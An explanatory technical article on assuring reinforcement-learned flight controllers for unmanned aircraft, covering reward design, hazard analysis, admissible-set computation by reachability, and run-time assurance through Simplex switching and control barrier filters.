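# Assuring learned flight controllers in unmanned aircraft: admissible states, penalties and training environments

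## Learned flight controllers and what assurance asks of them

Software keeps an unmanned aircraft in the air without a pilot on board, sometimes with a person supervising from the ground. For most of the history of these aircraft, engineers have written that software line by line. A learned flight controller is instead a function, usually a neural network, that a training program fits by trial and error, mostly in simulation. The function, which researchers call a policy, maps the aircraft's measured state (position, speed, attitude and so on) to control commands. Assurance means showing, with evidence that a sceptical outsider can check, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The result is an assurance case, a structured argument with the evidence attached.

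Learned controllers have flown well for years. *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a network that steadied a simulated four-rotor drone from random starting positions, speeds and attitudes. The drone hit the ground in 4% of 100 trials, compared with 71% under a linear model predictive controller, a conventional method that plans ahead with a simplified model of the aircraft. Many of the starts were far from level flight, where a linear model is least accurate, so the comparison somewhat favors the network. By 2025, a neural controller had beaten human world-champion pilots in a drone race, according to *SkyDreamer* (2025). But winning a race doesn't show how often the same controller would fly over spectators, and a 4% failure rate, though impressive for such difficult starts, would be unacceptable for an aircraft in service.

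### Where a learned policy can sit

Engineers divide the control of an aircraft into layers, each of which turns a coarse instruction into a finer one. For example, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) might have to inspect a mast. Mission planning picks the order of the inspection points and the route home. Guidance works out how the drone should move to reach the next point, such as accelerating left at 2 metres per second squared. A quadrotor can accelerate sideways only by tilting, and to hold its height while doing so it must tilt by the angle whose tangent is 2/9.81, about 11.5 degrees. Attitude control produces that tilt through rotation rates and torques. The actuators are the bottom layer. Here they are four motors, which speed up on one side and slow down on the other. On a winged aircraft, they would move the control surfaces and the throttle.

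In a conventional autopilot the attitude layer is often a cascade of PID controllers, short formulas that compute a correction from the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. A learned policy can replace one or more layers. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (2022) sorts learned controllers by their output: a velocity, a total thrust with three rotation rates (the commands professional drone pilots prefer), or a separate thrust for each rotor. *Using Simulation Optimization to Improve Zero-shot Policy Transfer of Quadrotors* (2022) covers a similar range. Its highest-level policy took 25 observations a second, chose thrust and tilt, and left the rest to two PID controllers. The next took 50 observations a second and chose thrust and rotation rates, with one PID controller beneath it. The lowest took 100 a second and commanded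 the motors directly, with no PID controller.

The lower the level at which a policy controls the aircraft, the more an assurer has to take on trust. If the policy commands thrust and rotation rates, the drone's mass is the only one of its physical properties that enters the equations, according to *Learning to Fly in Seconds* (2023). If it commands the motors directly, the equations also include the drone's inertia, its geometry and the thrust curves of its motors, and a simulator can get any of these wrong. Researchers still pursue direct motor control because it may perform better and because the hardware now allows it. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) reports a network running on the small processor of an off-the-shelf flight controller. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, now has a learned end-to-end module, which its *RAPTOR* documentation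 labels experimental and for use at the user's own risk.

A high position is no guarantee of safety either. A policy that only picks waypoints can send a perfectly stable aircraft into closed airspace.

### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

Suppose the inspection drone has to fly 20 metres to a point beside the mast and hover there, without going below an altitude floor of 2 metres. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a policy, requires this task to be specified in a particular form.

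The state is the policy's input. Here it consists of twelve numbers, three each for position relative to the target, velocity, attitude and rotation rate. The action is the policy's output, a set of four motor commands sent 100 times a second. After each action, the simulator moves the drone according to its equations of motion and computes a reward, a single number that the designer has defined. In this example the reward is 1 − d/20, where d is the distance to the target in metres, so it is 0 at the start and 1 per step for a perfect hover. An episode is one attempt, and it ends after ten seconds (1,000 steps) or at a crash.

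Training adds up the rewards of an episode into a return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early rewards count for more than late ones. With γ = 0.99, an endless perfect hover has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The aim of training is to maximise the expected return, which is the average of G over all the starting positions, gusts and sensor errors that the simulator can produce. The training algorithm runs thousands of episodes or more, identifies which actions led to better returns than usual, and adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that scale the signals between its units) to make those actions more likely. Through these adjustments, the network learns to tilt in order to move sideways without being given a rule for it.

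The discount factor, γ, determines how much future rewards and penalties count in training. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 for a crash five seconds (500 steps) away is multiplied by 0.99^500, or about 0.0066. It then counts for only 0.66 at the moment of decision, less than the reward for a single step of good hovering. By the time the crash is near enough for the penalty to count for much, the drone may have no way to avoid it. With γ = 0.999, the same penalty counts for about 61.

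### Why tracing code to requirements stops working

Conventional assurance of flight software depends on traceability. Under DO-178C, the standard that civil aviation authorities accept for airborne software, developers break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can implement them, and they record the link at every step. A requirement that the autopilot never command a bank angle above 45 degrees becomes a comparison and an assignment in the source code. A reviewer can point to the line, and a tester can write one test case below 45 degrees and one above. Developers also trace the code back to the requirements, and they have to justify or remove any code that no requirement explains. Coverage measurements then show whether the tests exercised all of the code. For the most critical software, the tests must also show the effect of each condition in each decision.

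A learned policy for the same hovering job could be a modest network with twelve inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and four outputs, which has 5,252 adjustable numbers. The program that evaluates the network is short. For the 2017 quadrotor, it was a series of matrix operations that took about 7 microseconds per decision. Conventional assurance handles this program easily, because the program only has to multiply the matrices correctly, and a single test run executes practically every line. But the 5,252 numbers determine how the aircraft behaves, and a reviewer can't identify any group of them as the altitude floor. Full code coverage is therefore almost no evidence of how the aircraft will fly. If the customer raises the floor from 2 metres to 3, the developer retrains the network, which can change any or all of the numbers, and the old test results don't apply to the new controller.

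Developers can and do state a requirement for the policy as a whole, such as "stays above 2 metres", and test against it. But tests only sample the possible states. With hand-written code, developers could justify extending the results to untested cases by reading the code, whereas a trained network needs some other justification.

### Limits and preferences

One option is to restrict the states that the aircraft may enter. In the most common arrangement, trusted software checks each command in flight and replaces any that would take the aircraft into a state it can't recover from. Checking only that the aircraft is above the floor is not enough, because a drone half a metre up and falling at 5 metres per second is still within that limit but is about to break it almost whatever its motors do. Engineers therefore work with a smaller admissible set, the states from which some available control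 keeps the aircraft within its limits from then on. Some of the 2017 quadrotor's starting states, such as upside down at full downward speed, were outside such a set, so recovery was impossible and more training would not have helped.

Designers can also penalise unsafe trajectories in training by subtracting from the reward whenever the simulated aircraft does something dangerous. *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) gives some idea of what extra reward terms do, although its terms concerned smooth and economical flight rather than safety limits. The researchers trained a policy for a drone with tilting rotors, then tested the effect of removing terms from the reward. Without the term for thrust allocation, average thrust rose and the rotor joints followed their commands less closely, though the task rewards alone were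 still enough for the drone to reach its target poses. The paper calls these terms "soft regularizers", which seems right because they influenced how the drone flew without imposing limits.

The remaining option is to change the environment in which the policy trains. A policy that has only flown one simulated drone in still air may depend on details of that drone that the real one doesn't share. With domain randomisation, the simulator draws a new mass, wind, control delay or level of sensor noise for each episode, so that only a policy that copes with the whole range earns a high return. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, a July 2026 review, still lists robustness to real-world disturbances as a key gap. The review points to Neural-Fly, which adapts during flight and has kept a drone stable through aggressive manoeuvres in winds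 above 12 metres per second. Such adaptation appeals to pilots but makes assurance harder, because the controller in flight is no longer quite the one that was tested.

Of these options, only restricting the states is meant to set a limit, a condition that holds for every command. Penalties and training environments produce preferences, which training may give up for more reward. Suppose policy A never goes below the floor and earns an average return of 80. Policy B flies lower to save time, earns 81 before penalties, and breaks the floor in one episode out of 200. If the penalty for breaking the floor is 100 and there is no discounting, B's expected return is 81 − 100/200 = 80.5. Training to maximize return therefore favors B, and a fleet that makes 10,000 flights with it will break the floor about 50 times.

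A penalty above 200 would reverse the choice between A and B, but no finite penalty sets a hard limit. With a penalty of P, a shortcut still scores higher whenever its gain is larger than P times the chance of a violation, which is always true if that chance is small enough. This may be fine in practice, since a violation rate of one in ten million flights would satisfy most people, but the rate can't be determined from the size of the penalty.

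Limits also have a weakness. The software that enforces a limit needs a model of the aircraft to predict where a command will take it, so the claim that the limit holds for every command is only as reliable as the model.

### What flies now

The best-known AI-flown aircraft of 2026 could all carry a pilot. On 16 July the US defence research agency DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was controlling an F-16 in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The jet is part of the VENOM programme, which converts standard F-16s into testbeds. A pilot stays in the cockpit and uses a switch to change between human and AI control, and the engineers did not change the jet's core software. DARPA wants the work to lead to pilots commanding teams of uncrewed aircraft. The announcement does not describe how the agent was trained.

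The X-62A VISTA is a heavily modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for research. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an AI agent aboard it used live data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights. The Air Force did not make the tests public until 4 August (The Aviationist, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, 2026). A programme that ran alongside, HAVE HOLIDAYS, is more interesting for assurance because it tested safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within operating limits set by its users. Kohler, who describes the programme for the Air Force in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, gives no figures for how often the rules had to intervene.

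The clearest case of learning comes from the Swedish manufacturer Saab. On 3 November 2026 it announced that one of its own agents had controlled a Gripen E fighter in air combat scenarios beyond visual range, after training for millions of simulated flight hours (Kolibowski (2026), *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E*). Saab mentions only "various AI techniques", but Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* describes agents that learn as the training system scores their actions against defined objectives, which broadly describes reinforcement learning. The method is not in doubt for Centaur, the agent from the defence company Helsing that flew on the Gripen E earlier. GovConExec, citing Helsing, reports that Centaur was trained by reinforcement learning over more than 500,000 flight hours. In slides on the Centaur project, Nilsson (2025), who heads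 the Saab unit responsible, said the goal was to develop an agent and fly it in an ordinary production aircraft in under six months.

Saab intends its agents for unmanned aircraft as well as for cockpits, but evidence from crewed testbeds is of limited use for unmanned aircraft. In a crewed test, a pilot ready to take over is both a good monitor and a good fallback, and six months may be enough to get an agent into the air under those conditions. An unmanned aircraft needs something else to detect trouble and take over.

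Uncrewed combat aircraft are also flying, and their makers call them autonomous, but an autonomous aircraft need not have any learned components. Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A Talon Blue taxied, took off, manoeuvred and landed by itself on its first flight, from Mojave, California (Ryan, 2026, *Northrop Talon Blue Makes First Autonomous Flight*). The company announced the flight on 3 October 2026 and released no further details (D'Urso, 2026, *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48 Flies for the First Time*). Craig Woolston, a Northrop vice president, had said in an interview sponsored by the company that August that an autonomous aircraft perceives, decides and acts without continuous human input, and that the Global Hawk surveillance drone already qualifies (Breaking Defense, 2026, *Project Talon Portfolio puts mission autonomy at the center*). Global Hawk first flew in 1998, long before anyone used the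 methods above to train neural networks to fly.

Woolston also said of the new aircraft, "We don't have to figure out how to fly autonomously." Northrop treats autonomous flight as a solved problem and puts the novelty in the mission software. On its Talon IQ testbed, partner companies run their mission software on top of existing flight controls. Shield AI (2026), one of those partners, calls this base "proven flight-autonomy hardware". Janes reports that the aircraft switched between combat-patrol software from different suppliers during a flight. So if any part of the YFQ-48A is learned, it is more likely to be the part that chooses what to do than the part that keeps the aircraft stable. This is a guess, because Woolston did not say in that interview whether any part is learned.

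The one serious accident among these uncrewed types seems to have had nothing to do with learning. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, General Atomics' aircraft for the same Air Force programme, crashed shortly after take-off and was a total loss. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), the safety review attributed the crash to an autopilot miscalculation for the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) reports that the autopilot was a new design for hard manoeuvring, with about 43 flights behind it, compared with 9.3 million flight hours on the company's standard one. It was a non-linear inversion autopilot, which works out its commands by running a model of the aircraft backwards, and engineers had to program the protective limits into it. "To protect the aircraft, you put all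 the limits on the commands," said David Alexander, the company's president. Software that guards a learned policy works in much the same way, and a wrong figure for the aircraft's weight would cause errors in it just as easily.

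## Deciding which states are admissible

Before software can guard a learned policy, someone has to choose the limits the software will enforce and then do the harder job of working out the admissible set for those limits.

### From losses to limits

Engineers usually derive the limits from a hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could do harm. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, carried one out for Have Leash, a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead. A trusted monitor would overrule the network when necessary to keep the wingman clear of the lead and inside a geofence (a boundary on the map that the aircraft must not cross). The wingman would be the X-62A VISTA or a Learjet, with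 a safety pilot on board.

System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is used to find design errors, human mistakes and bad interactions between components, as well as broken parts. It starts from the losses the people involved would not accept. Hobbs and colleagues list five: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure of the mission. They then list six hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a loss, and turn each into a constraint. Flying too close to another aircraft or to terrain could cause any of the first three losses, so the aircraft must keep a minimum separation. Leaving the allowed airspace could cause any of the first four, so the aircraft must stay inside it.

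The monitor that overrules the network would enforce these two constraints. Two other hazards are loss of control and excessively aggressive manoeuvres. The test aircraft already have a separate system for these, which tracks quantities such as angle of attack and load factor. The remaining constraints, on storing the test data and carrying out the planned operations, aren't limits on how the aircraft flies.

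Next, the analysts diagram who controls what. For each command or piece of feedback, they ask what happens if it comes in the wrong context, doesn't come at all, comes too early or too late, or lasts for the wrong length of time. One signal carries the lead's position to the wingman. If that position is wrong, the wingman's software could compute a safe separation while the two aircraft converge, so the requirements include plausibility checks on the signal at both ends.

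None of this proves that the list is complete. Three of the six hazards came from earlier studies of crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together, a fourth came from the rules for an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, and interviews supplied many of the accident scenarios. A hazard that nobody involved had thought of would be missing.

### Limits as functions

Software needs each constraint as a number that it can compute from the state. By convention this is a function h(x), where x is the state, that is zero or positive while the aircraft respects the limit and negative otherwise. For the wingman, h is the straight-line distance to the lead minus the minimum separation. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use five functions of this kind in a safety system that they tested on the X-62A in September 2024:

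- h₁ = N − N_min and h₂ = N_max − N, for the load factor N (how many g the pilot feels)
- h₃ = H − H_min and h₄ = H_max − H, for the altitude H
- h₅ = n · (p − p_f), for the fence, where p is the aircraft's horizontal position, p_f is a point on the fence, and n is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the fence into the permitted area

The last of these is simply the distance to the fence, with a minus sign on the wrong side.

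The aircraft respects every limit when the smallest of the five numbers is at least zero, so a single function covers them all:

h(x) = min(h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄, h₅)

The states where h(x) ≥ 0 make up the constraint set. The flight tests used load factor limits of 0.2 and 4 g, a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. For an aircraft pulling 3.5 g at 21,000 feet, 3,000 feet from a fence, the constraint functions equal 3.3 and 0.5 g, and 2,300, 1,700 and 3,000 feet. The smallest number is 0.5, so h is positive and no limit is broken. Only the sign of h means much, because the functions have different units. A designer who wants to use h as a safety margin has to scale them first.

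### Why obeying the limit now is not enough

Suppose the inspection drone is flying straight at a geofence at 15 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 225/10 = 22.5 metres. At 20 metres from the fence it is still inside the constraint set, but even with full braking it will reach the fence at 5 metres per second and stop 2.5 metres beyond it. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same problem for a wingman that is still at a legal distance from its lead but closing too fast to avoid a collision.

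A better function for the fence subtracts the stopping distance from the distance d:

h = d − v²/(2a)

At 20 metres from the fence, h is −2.5. At 30 metres it is 7.5, so a drone flying towards the fence at 15 metres per second has half a second left before it must brake. For a drone that is hovering or flying away from the fence, the second term does not apply, so h = d. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. Singletary and colleagues report stopping a quadrotor short of a fence from over 100 kilometres per hour. At the braking rate used here, stopping from 100 kilometres per hour would take about 77 metres.

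Control theorists describe the difference between the two functions in terms of invariance. A set of states is forward invariant under a particular controller if every flight that starts in the set stays in it for good. It is control-invariant if at least one controller, working within the limits of the actuators, can make it forward invariant. The set d ≥ 0 is not control-invariant, as the drone at 20 metres shows. The set h ≥ 0 is. If the drone brakes at a rate b, then d shrinks at the rate v while the stopping distance shrinks at the rate vb/a, so

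dh/dt = −v(1 − b/a)

Under full braking, b = a and h stays constant until the drone stops. At that point h equals d, so a drone that started with h ≥ 0 stops without crossing the fence. With gentler braking h falls, which is harmless as long as h stays positive.

Some limits can be enforced by restricting the command alone. In the model Singletary and colleagues use, the load factor follows the command with a short lag and never overshoots, so restricting the command to between 0.2 and 4 g is enough to keep the load factor in that range. Position is harder to control because a command changes the acceleration, which changes the speed, which then changes the position.

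One set of limits can have many control-invariant sets. The hovering states inside the fence form one, but a drone confined to it could never move. Designers want the largest, which Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, calls the maximal safe set. States that satisfy the limits but lie outside this set, such as 20 metres at 15 metres per second, are known as inevitable collision states.

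The STPA of Have Leash led Hobbs and colleagues to the same idea. Before handing control to the network, someone had to check that the wingman was far enough from the geofence for the monitor to prevent a violation. The check is needed again if the fence moves. A drone 30 metres from the fence and approaching it at 15 metres per second has h = 7.5, but if an operator moves the fence 10 metres closer, h drops to −2.5. Have Leash assumes that the fence changes only while the safety pilot is flying. An unmanned aircraft would have to check a new fence before accepting it.

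### Computing the largest admissible set

The fence formula takes only a few lines of algebra because it ignores everything except distance and speed. A real quadrotor has to tilt by about 27 degrees to brake at 5 metres per second squared, and it keeps approaching the fence while it tilts. The calculation therefore has to include tilt and rotation rate, which makes a formula much harder to find. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead computes numerically which states are admissible.

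Let h be the plain limit function, such as the distance to the fence. The method gives every state a value V, the smallest h that the aircraft will encounter from then on if it uses its controls as well as possible. Some sequence of commands can keep the aircraft within its limits if and only if V is zero or positive. When there is wind, or another vehicle that might behave badly, the calculation assumes the worst behaviour within stated bounds, which makes the problem a game between the controller and the disturbance.

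A standard solver divides the range of every state variable into intervals, which produces a grid of cells. As Derajić describes it, each cell's V starts equal to its h. The solver then goes back a short time step and, for each cell, finds the command that leads to the highest V, assuming the worst disturbance. It stores that V or the cell's h, whichever is lower, and repeats the process until the values stop changing.

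For the drone at 20 metres and 15 metres per second, V is 20 with no look-ahead. Looking one second ahead, the best the drone can do is brake to 10 metres per second with 7.5 metres left, so V is 7.5. At two seconds V is 0, and at three seconds the drone has stopped and V is −2.5. Looking further ahead doesn't change this value, which agrees with the formula. The horizon has to be long enough, since a two-second calculation would have classified the state as just about safe.

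In continuous time the procedure becomes an equation:

min{ ∂V/∂t + max_u min_w ∇V · f(x, u, w), h(x) − V } = 0

Here f is the rate at which the state changes under command u and disturbance w. The first term propagates V backward in time along the best available trajectory, and the second keeps V from exceeding the current h.

The difficulty is the size of the grid. With 51 steps per variable and four bytes per cell, storing V takes:

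| State variables | Cells | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (distance and speed) | 2,601 | 10 kilobytes |
| 4 | 6.8 million | 27 megabytes |
| 6 | 17.6 billion | 70 gigabytes |
| 12 (the full quadrotor) | 3 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 billion terabytes |

Each additional variable multiplies the number of cells by 51. Even 51 steps are fairly coarse, since over 100 metres they give one step every two metres.

Faster hardware has done little to raise the number of dimensions that reachability analysis can handle. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, say problems become intractable at about five dimensions. Eleven years later, Derajić gives the practical limit as roughly five or six. Computation within that range has become much faster. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solve a four-variable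 problem with 31 steps per variable in 16 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card, fast enough to recompute the set in flight. With 51 steps, the same kind of problem has about 7 times as many grid cells but takes about 14 times as long (0.22 seconds), partly because a finer grid also needs shorter time steps. Weekly and Bayen say that the exponential scaling is unchanged.

Some problems can be split into smaller ones. If a drone's motion towards a fence were independent of its motion towards the ground, two grids of 2,601 cells each could replace one of 6.8 million. Chen and Tomlin show how to combine the solutions to such smaller problems into the exact answer. But a quadrotor uses the same thrust to hold its height and to brake, so the split is only approximate.

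Another option is to train a neural network to approximate V. In *Contract2Reach*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of doing this on a quadrotor with 13 state variables. They simulated flights from a million random starting states, using the controller implied by the network, and counted the states that the network had labelled safe but from which the flight failed. At each method's best setting, these made up between 0.14% and 3.71% of the states labelled safe. The researchers had no exact solution to compare with.

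Even the lowest of those error rates is hard to interpret, because errors matter most at the edge of the set, where few randomly sampled states fall. A safety filter that intervenes only when it has to will let the aircraft fly up to that edge. On a 40-variable system with a known solution, the method with the lowest error rate (0.25%) produced the wrong number of boundary curves in 72 of the 100 cross-sections that Lee and colleagues examined. In 9 cross-sections it produced no boundary at all.

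Derajić's design prevents the network from labelling a state beyond the fence as safe, however badly the training goes. Since V can never exceed the present h, the network learns only how much to subtract from h, and that amount can't be negative. For the drone, the correct amount is the stopping distance of 22.5 metres. The network can still subtract too little, and if it subtracts 19 metres, it labels the drone at 20 metres as safe. Because of these difficulties, some designers use a smaller set that they can derive from a trusted backup manoeuvre instead of seeking the largest one.

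### Errors of specification

The simplest error is to leave out a hazard, because even a perfect calculation won't then protect the aircraft from it. In Have Leash the hazard was flying too close to "other aircraft or terrain", but the collision formula contains only the distance to the lead. It relies on assumptions to cover the rest, including a minimum altitude that rules out terrain and an absence of other traffic. Hobbs and colleagues also list "soft" constraints that the monitor doesn't enforce. One is to stay at least 50 feet from the path the lead has flown in the last 60 seconds, because lingering in its jet wash can cause loss of control, one of their six hazards. This constraint doesn't fit easily into h(x), since it depends on where the lead was up to a minute ago. They use the soft constraints to train the network and leave any intervention to the safety pilot, but an unmanned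 aircraft would have no safety pilot aboard.

People also make mistakes when they turn words into formulas. Another soft constraint asks the wingman to close at less than 10 feet per second when it is 100 to 300 feet from the lead, but the printed formula contains only a relative speed, without the limit of 10 or an inequality. Singletary and colleagues describe a box-shaped fence for a quadrotor with "side lengths" r, but their formula, r² − (p − c)² ≥ 0, lets the drone fly up to a distance r to either side of the centre c, so the box is twice as wide as described. These may be errors only in the writing, but an engineer who wanted a box 100 metres wide and entered r = 100 would put each side 50 metres too far out, and the safety software would enforce the larger box.

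Limits that look reasonable separately can also conflict. In a level turn, an aircraft at bank angle φ has a load factor of 1/cos φ and a turning radius of V²/(g tan φ), where V is now its airspeed. Suppose the airspeed is 150 metres per second, the load factor limit is 2 g, and the geofence is a square 2 kilometres wide. The aircraft can then bank at up to 60 degrees, so its tightest circle is about 2.6 kilometres across. That circle doesn't fit inside the fence, so in level flight at that speed the aircraft must eventually break one limit or the other. With a limit of 4 g, the circle shrinks to 1.2 kilometres and fits.

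For the same reason, the order of calculation matters. Taking the minimum of all the limits first and then computing the admissible set for the combination is safe. Computing a set for each limit and then taking the overlap is quicker, but the overlap can include states where one limit requires a left turn and another a right turn.

An admissible set can also be too small to be useful. If the mast stands 4 metres inside the fence and the designer adds a 5-metre buffer, the drone can't reach the mast. Pessimistic braking assumptions also shrink the set. At 20 metres, assuming a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared instead of 5 lowers the permitted speed from 14 to 9 metres per second. Derajić notes that worst-case planning can make a robot freeze in a dense crowd, because it rules out every way forward as too dangerous.

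Collision counts don't show whether a set of admissible states is too small. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) demonstrates this with a trivial method that admits only states from which the drone cannot reach an obstacle, and so never collides. In the same tests, on a quadrotor with ten state variables, the learned method had collisions in at most 0.16% of simulated flights. It recovered 99.5% of the reference safe set among sparse obstacles, but only 79% among dense ones. An assurer needs both the collision rate and the share of the safe set recovered. For Have Leash, Hobbs and colleagues treat a failed mission as a loss, partly because repeating the flight exposes the crew to danger again, so a set too small for the task would also count as a safety problem.

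Other traffic is the hardest case, because the danger depends on more than the aircraft's own state. Suppose two drones meet head-on, each flying at 15 metres per second. If both brake at 5 metres per second squared, they need 45 metres between them. If only one brakes, it takes 3 seconds to stop, and the other covers 45 metres in that time. They then need 67.5 metres to avoid colliding before the first has stopped, and the other drone is still approaching. Stopping in a hover, which is safe beside a fence, is therefore not safe in front of traffic. The drone has to dodge, and whether it can depends on what the other drone does.

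The calculation must therefore include the other aircraft's motion. In level flight at a fixed speed, each aircraft has three state variables, two for position and one for heading. Only the relative position and heading of two aircraft matter for a collision, so their six variables reduce to three. Weekly and Bayen solve a standard three-variable problem in 9 milliseconds, treating the other aircraft as an opponent that tries to cause a collision. A third aircraft would add three more variables. Derajić avoids the larger grid by reusing the two-vehicle solution for each obstacle and combining the results in flight, although a manoeuvre that avoids one aircraft may lead towards another.

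In Have Leash, the safety pilot takes over if another aircraft comes close. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that light aircraft may use the planned test area without contact with the test team. An unmanned aircraft in the same airspace would need to detect such traffic and account for it in its admissible set, or its operator would have to fly it somewhere that other aircraft can't enter.

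## Keeping the aircraft in the admissible set during flight

Once engineers have an admissible set, trusted onboard software must stop the learned policy's commands from taking the aircraft out of it. This is called run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an approach in which engineers design the safety mechanism separately from the main controller. This suits a learned policy because the developer can retrain it without redoing the safety argument, as long as that argument relies only on the monitor and the fallback.

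The trusted software can replace the policy's command entirely, correct it as little as possible, or mix it with a safe command.

### Switching to a backup controller

Computer scientists developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to let engineers safely upgrade control software while a system was running. A trusted monitor checks the aircraft's state at intervals. The untrusted controller flies the aircraft as long as the state passes the check. If the state fails the check, a switch gives full control to a trusted backup controller.

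For the inspection drone, the backup could be full braking to a hover. The monitor computes h = d − v²/(2a), the distance to the fence minus the stopping distance, and switches to the backup when h reaches zero. For a drone that flies at 15 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the switch happens 22.5 metres from the fence.

In practice the monitor has to switch earlier, because it can't intervene between checks. Suppose it checks ten times a second and the policy accelerates towards the fence at 5 metres per second squared just after a check. By the next check the drone has covered 1.5 metres and its stopping distance has grown to 24 metres, so the monitor should have switched about 25.6 metres from the fence. With one check a second, it should have switched at 57.5 metres.

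Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a theorem prover (software that checks every step of a proof) to establish a general rule for Simplex systems. To apply the rule, a designer has to prove three things:

- The aircraft starts within its limits, in a state that either passes the monitor's check or is one the backup can handle.
- Whatever the untrusted controller does between two checks, the aircraft stays within its limits, and if the next check fails, the backup can still handle the state.
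- From any such state, the backup keeps the aircraft within its limits.

None of this requires looking inside the neural network, but the designer needs some bound on what the network can make the aircraft do, such as a top speed.

One example is a fixed-wing aircraft in a circular airspace. The untrusted learned controller may fly only in an inner circle. When the aircraft strays into the ring outside it, the backup turns the aircraft until it faces the centre and then flies straight there. The ring must be as wide as the distance flown between two checks plus the diameter of the turn. The inner circle needs a radius of more than 2(Vx + Vy)/ω, where Vx and Vy are the speed limits along the two axes and ω is the turn rate, because otherwise the turning aircraft might never face the centre. With limits of 20 metres per second on each axis, a turn rate of 0.5 radians per second and one check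 a second, the ring is 141 metres wide and the inner circle needs a radius of more than 160 metres. At 160 metres, the learned controller can use only about 28% of the airspace.

A monitor can leave a smaller safety margin if it simulates what the policy will do next and switches only when the policy is about to break a limit, but *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows why this can fail. If the drone is 20 metres from the fence at 15 metres per second and the policy holds that speed, a one-second simulation ends with the drone 5 metres inside the fence. The monitor lets the policy continue, although the drone is already too close to stop in time. Looking 1.5 seconds ahead would be enough at this speed, but at 30 metres per second the monitor would need to look 3 seconds ahead. Any fixed look-ahead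 is too short for some systems.

The safe alternative is to switch to the backup before the aircraft leaves the recoverable set, the states from which that particular backup can keep it safe. But Miller and colleagues also show that this can be overcautious. A policy that has learned to dodge oncoming traffic might fly safely through states from which a backup that only brakes would fail, but the monitor still has to switch because nothing guarantees that the policy will dodge.

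The main advantage of Simplex is that an assurer has to trust very little. It also has the clearest route into regulation. ASTM International, a standards body, has published a standard practice for run-time assurance on aircraft (F3269-21), and NASA has issued preliminary recommendations. The main disadvantage is that Simplex intervenes abruptly, switching the drone from whatever the policy was doing to full braking.

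### Correcting the command as little as possible

A control barrier function makes a gentler intervention possible. Instead of waiting for h to reach zero, the filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant. When h is large, the margin may fall quickly. The permitted rate of decrease shrinks as h does, and at h = 0 the margin may not fall further. With α = 1 per second, h takes at least 0.7 seconds to halve, however small it is, so it never crosses zero.

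For the fence, let u be the acceleration towards it, which is negative when the drone brakes. The earlier formula for dh/dt becomes −v(1 + u/a), so the condition on u is

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

At 30 metres from the fence and 15 metres per second, h is 7.5. With α = 1 the limit is 5 × (7.5/15 − 1) = −2.5, so the drone has to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or harder. With α = 2 the limit is 0, and the drone only has to stop accelerating. The limits at other distances, for the same speed, are:

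| Distance to fence (m) | h (m) | Limit on u with α = 1 (m/s²) | Limit on u with α = 2 (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 37.5 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| 30 | 7.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 22.5 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

A small α makes the drone brake early and gently. As α increases, the filter overrides the policy later and the drone brakes harder. If α is very large, the filter does almost nothing until h is close to zero, which is nearly the same as Simplex switching. For any α, the filter never requires more than full braking while h is at least zero.

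The filter then picks the permitted command closest to the one the policy chose:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

For the drone, the filter outputs the smaller of the policy's command and the limit. At 30 metres with α = 1, it replaces an acceleration of 1 with braking at 2.5, but passes on a command to brake at 3 unchanged. For an aircraft with several controls, the squared difference needs weights to determine how a correction is divided between, for example, roll rate and acceleration. Because the condition is linear in the command, minimising the squared difference is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. With only one condition, the solution has an explicit formula.

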